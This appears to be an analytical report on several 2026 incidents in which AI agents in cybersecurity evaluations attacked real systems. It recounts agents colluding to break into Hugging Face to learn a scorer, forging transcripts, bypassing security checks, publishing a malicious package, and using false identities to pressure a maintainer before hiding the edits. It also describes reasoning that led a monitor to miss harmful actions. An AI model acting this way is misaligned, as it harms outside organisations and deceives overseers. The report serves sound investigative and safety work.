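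In the table, a claim is supported if the evidence meets the minimum set for it, or if events during the incident provided much the same evidence as the missing experiment would have. It is unsupported if investigators looked for evidence and found little or none, or found evidence against it. It is undetermined if the evidence fits more than one explanation.

| Agents | The act achieved the result | They chose it as a means | They knew that people would object | They hid it or had a further goal |
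|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, against Hugging Face | Unsupported | Supported for the work against the scorer, undetermined for many who joined the attack | Supported for agents that wrote that it was out of scope | Undetermined |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported | Undetermined | Unsupported | Unsupported |
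| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | Unsupported | Supported | Undetermined | Unsupported |
| Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | Unsupported | Supported | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Most of these agents got into real systems, but no report shows that any of them passed as a result. They may still have intended to get in, just as a burglar who finds a safe empty still meant to open it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

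From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in that way, so OpenAI accidentally gave many agents impossible tasks. According to METR, many agents started looking for a way to cheat, and most of these had impossible tasks. Some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

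Late on 8 July, one agent used the store to ask for help. More than 50 others were posting there within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most wanted to find out how the ExploitGym scorer worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

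Search explains part of this well. If 20,000 agents were running and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the message channel, there was an 86% chance that at least one would. The channel may not have been very hard to find. Other agents had set up a separate message board about five hours earlier, and the agent that started the main one did not know about it. OpenAI researchers also told METR that these models had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, so using one may have been a habit by July.

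The break-in spread as agents copied one another. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to read files on the company's servers. When another agent confirmed that the method worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Counting this as 700 separate decisions to attack a company would be a mistake, particularly since agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied a cheat that appeared to have worked.

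### A check that did not exist

The best evidence of purpose is the agents' mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program. METR believes that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted it and received full marks. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way.

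The agents spent days trying to get around this imaginary check. Some tried to replace their target with an easier one, some tried to falsify their transcripts, and others tried to learn how the scorer worked, which led them to attack Hugging Face. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to look for the first place it appeared. They sometimes warned new agents not to look at their own flags.

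The agents avoided the one piece of text that guaranteed a pass. An agent shaped only by what the scorer actually rewarded would have had no reason to do this. The avoidance makes sense only given what the agents believed. They could not have learned that belief by trial and error during the incident, because submitting an answer ended the run. Training might have given them a general habit of evading checks, but they still had to work out what this particular check would look for.

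Something like outcome devaluation happened too. An agent that thought it was poisoned expected to fail, so it valued its own score less. Other agents recruited such agents for experiments that could wreck the recruits' runs. One recruit with a large budget left agreed to end its run early, reasoning "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent that still expected to pass cancelled its own experiment because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the likely benefit. These are a few striking cases from a very large set of transcripts rather than a comparison of rates, but they are all consistent with outcome devaluation.

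The evidence is weaker for agents that joined the attack once it was under way. METR had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of those that joined in the busiest hour, and each could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
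| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped it would turn up something useful. Such an agent may have been following a vague plan to get a pass, or it may have been doing what every other agent on the board was doing, and nobody tested which explanation was right.

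### What the agents knew and what they hid

Under ExploitGym's instructions, only the specified weakness counted, and many agents wrote that they were going beyond those instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

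These statements are strong evidence of knowledge because METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. The agents also sometimes acted on limits they recognised. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others first. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. One agent declined to take part because the attack was malicious.

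However, the investigators looked for this kind of reasoning in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they can't say what share of the 700 had it. A wider scan found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. In some cases the agent reasoned that reporting was not its task, and in others it saw no easy way to do it. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents had the authority to deal with them.

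Concealment was common, but nearly all of it was aimed at the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts; an earlier estimate using looser criteria was around 50%. At least 96 transcripts contained forged entries, although all the forgeries that METR noticed were small tests. Whenever an agent explained why it wanted to tamper, the reason was to fool the scorer. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though it revealed their plans to anyone reading the transcripts. An agent trying to hide from its developers would probably have disguised its reasoning too.

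There were exceptions. One agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like routine testing, apparently to get it past whoever read it. Other agents worked around automated security checks at both companies, usually only when a check blocked their next step. The investigators could not rule out that their scans had missed more serious deception.

The agents may also have had a goal beyond their own scores, since many gave up something to help the others. Some left scripts behind to send back information about the scorer after their runs had ended, when it could no longer help them. One agent was reluctant to sacrifice its run but decided that the information had "high value to many". The prompt hadn't asked for this. But one OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have been applying a habit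 of teamwork in the wrong place. To decide between these explanations, we would need to see whether the same concern for other agents predicts what the model does in quite different tasks.

### Limits of the Hugging Face investigation

No one can currently test whether the tampering would stop if the agents were told that the scorer ignored transcripts. The investigators could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted access.

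The agreed questions also didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, and OpenAI redacted some details of the research model's training. This information would be directly relevant to the habit explanation. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the attack in which none of eight Claude models attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. If OpenAI's research model had been rewarded for many exploits in training, that may also have led it to attack.

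AI agents did much of the analysis, because there were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described the disguised code submission without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but doubted that they would have spotted a lie.

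The report itself contains reasons to doubt the investigation's independence. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but say that they depend on good relations with AI companies and that worry about discouraging future investigations affected some of their judgement calls.

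The strongest reply is that OpenAI supplied more evidence after the investigators complained. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. The investigators wrote in a draft that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators traced 100 random messages to the agents that had sent them and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI had picked out a flattering sample from those days, but it doesn't help answer the questions that were out of scope.

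### Anthropic's models on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a different kind of failure. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In six of 141,006 runs, models attacked the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

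By September, Anthropic had found a seventh run and changed its mind about the others. It wrote, "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," because they rested only on what Claude said it believed. The later experiments make it possible to distinguish models that acted on a false belief from those that carried on after the belief had come into question.

The incident with the internal research model is mostly a case of false belief. The model's practice target shut down partway through the task, and while looking for it the model reached the internet. After a long series of tests, it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system, recognised the name of a real company, and stopped.

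In July, Anthropic cited that decision as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did when they added a statement to its reasoning saying that the environment was real. So its behaviour depended on whether it took the environment to be real, and during the attack it behaved as it did in the reruns that looked simulated. The reruns also show that a single reassuring transcript can mislead people as easily as an alarming one.

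The model's belief seems to have been biased, though, towards whichever answer let it continue. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model itself had read only 31% of it that way. When the researchers offered it a way to end the task without penalty, it accepted every time, within four turns of losing its target. This suggests that the attack was a means of finishing the task, although the model may also have taken the offer as a sign that giving up was acceptable.

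In the seventh run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had even less choice. It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times, then attacked machines that it nearly always described as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this run less closely, but nothing in it so far suggests that the model knew people would object.

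Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In four runs, it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised in all four that the company was real, and attacked anyway. Asked during the attack whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. The reruns support this answer:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
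|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Further proof that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, but a ban on access did. In the incident, the model behaved as it did when nothing prohibited access, so the claim that it knew people would object is unsupported. It was still careless, since it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When researchers asked who exactly had authorised the attack, it always admitted that nobody had, but such a pointed question could have prompted the thought.

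It is also less clear than it seems whether Opus 4.7 chose the attack as a means to get the flag. Attacking a company with the target's name is close to what the exercise had asked for, so a model with plenty of practice at such exercises might do it out of habit. None of the reruns tested this by making the flag worthless and checking whether the model still attacked.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the doubt it argued away

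Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It planned to publish a malicious software package that its fictional target would install. To do so, it needed an account on a public package registry, and to register, it needed an email address. Many email providers required a phone number, so it looked for a free one, then for money to buy one, and finally found a provider that didn't require one. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Each time a route failed, the model switched to another that served the same purpose, which habit or blind search would be unlikely to produce.

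Early on, the model considered that it might be on the real internet and wrote that publishing the package would then be "NOT okay". It then immediately concluded that the internet was probably simulated. It never tested this systematically, and it treated later evidence that the internet was real, such as security scanners installing its package, as part of the simulation.

Anthropic's experiments give mixed evidence of intent. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence one piece at a time judged 79% of it to be real, but during the incident the model had made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the target was real, shortly before the model committed to its plan, the rate at which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. However, when Anthropic added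 one line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

If Mythos 5 had known all along that its target was real and did not care, that line should have changed little. If it had honestly believed in the simulation, raising its doubts should have made it more cautious. The results fit a model that would not attack a target it was certain was real, but would proceed while some doubt remained. They also fit a model that had got into the habit of continuing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

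The distinction between a mistake and misalignment depends on what the agent knew, so it doesn't clearly cover an agent that suspects its action could do harm and goes ahead without checking. A man who suspects that a gun is loaded and pulls the trigger without checking doesn't know that he will hurt anyone, but few people would call it a mistake. Anthropic calls such behaviour recklessness and counts it as misalignment. An investigator can do the same, as long as the report doesn't claim that the model knew what it only suspected.

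Training only partly explains the behavior. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. This was correct, since the websites and applications were mock-ups. A model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. But these excuses became rarer as training went on, so the scorer does not seem to have been rewarding them, and Anthropic found no single cause.

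Anthropic found no attempt by any of its models to conceal evidence of their actions, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when researchers described its answer as a private note, in 27% of cases, compared with 13% otherwise. That is a reason to distrust its answers to people, but it concerns doubts the model expressed under questioning, not its behavior during the attack.

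The model's stated belief still affected monitoring. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in this incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

### Deceiving a real person

Mythos 5 also took most of the out-of-scope actions in the incident that AISI reported in August. The institute had tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two simulated networks, with open internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

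Those nine runs are not independent evidence of a tendency. Most of the activity came from one agent, which left reusable accounts and public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used them. As with Hugging Face, an investigator has to separate what agents came up with from what they inherited.

In the most serious case, the agent proposed malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

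Out-Law News quotes AISI as calling the attacks "unprompted". The word fits the deception, which nobody had requested, but it fits the hacking less well, since the task was to hack something. The agent's instructions did not forbid social engineering or limit its use of the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

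The false identities are good evidence that the agent chose its acts as means to an end. The identities had no use except to win approval for the code, and the agent changed its approach when it did not get approval. The agent's edits after it was challenged also meet part of the standard for concealment, since it hid more once a person had become suspicious.

Whether the agent was scheming depends on whether it thought the maintainer was a real person. If it took him for a scripted character, then as far as it knew it was cheating at a game rather than deceiving someone. AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not say when, or how far, the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI wrote with suitable care that the targets "were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agent believed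 about them.

Later simulations by Anthropic show that the first possibility is serious. They included elements of the company's own incidents and of this one, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the systems and the people were real. However, these environments were simulated, so the model may have noticed something that revealed this. It had also argued itself out of its doubts in the package incident, so its statements are not enough to settle what it believed about the maintainer.

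### Overreach to finish a task

In all of these incidents, agents went far beyond what anyone had authorised while trying to complete difficult or impossible tasks. METR found more generally in 2026 that such overreach is routine. It added that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which AI agents had committed egregious acts to gain long-term power.

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to an exception, because agents collected credentials and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. But nearly all the uses they described for this access concerned the scorer, and many were willing to end their own runs to learn more about the scorer. An agent trying to secure lasting power would have had more reason to keep itself running. This is evidence only about what these agents were pursuing over a few days in July. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave out some questions,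 including whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.
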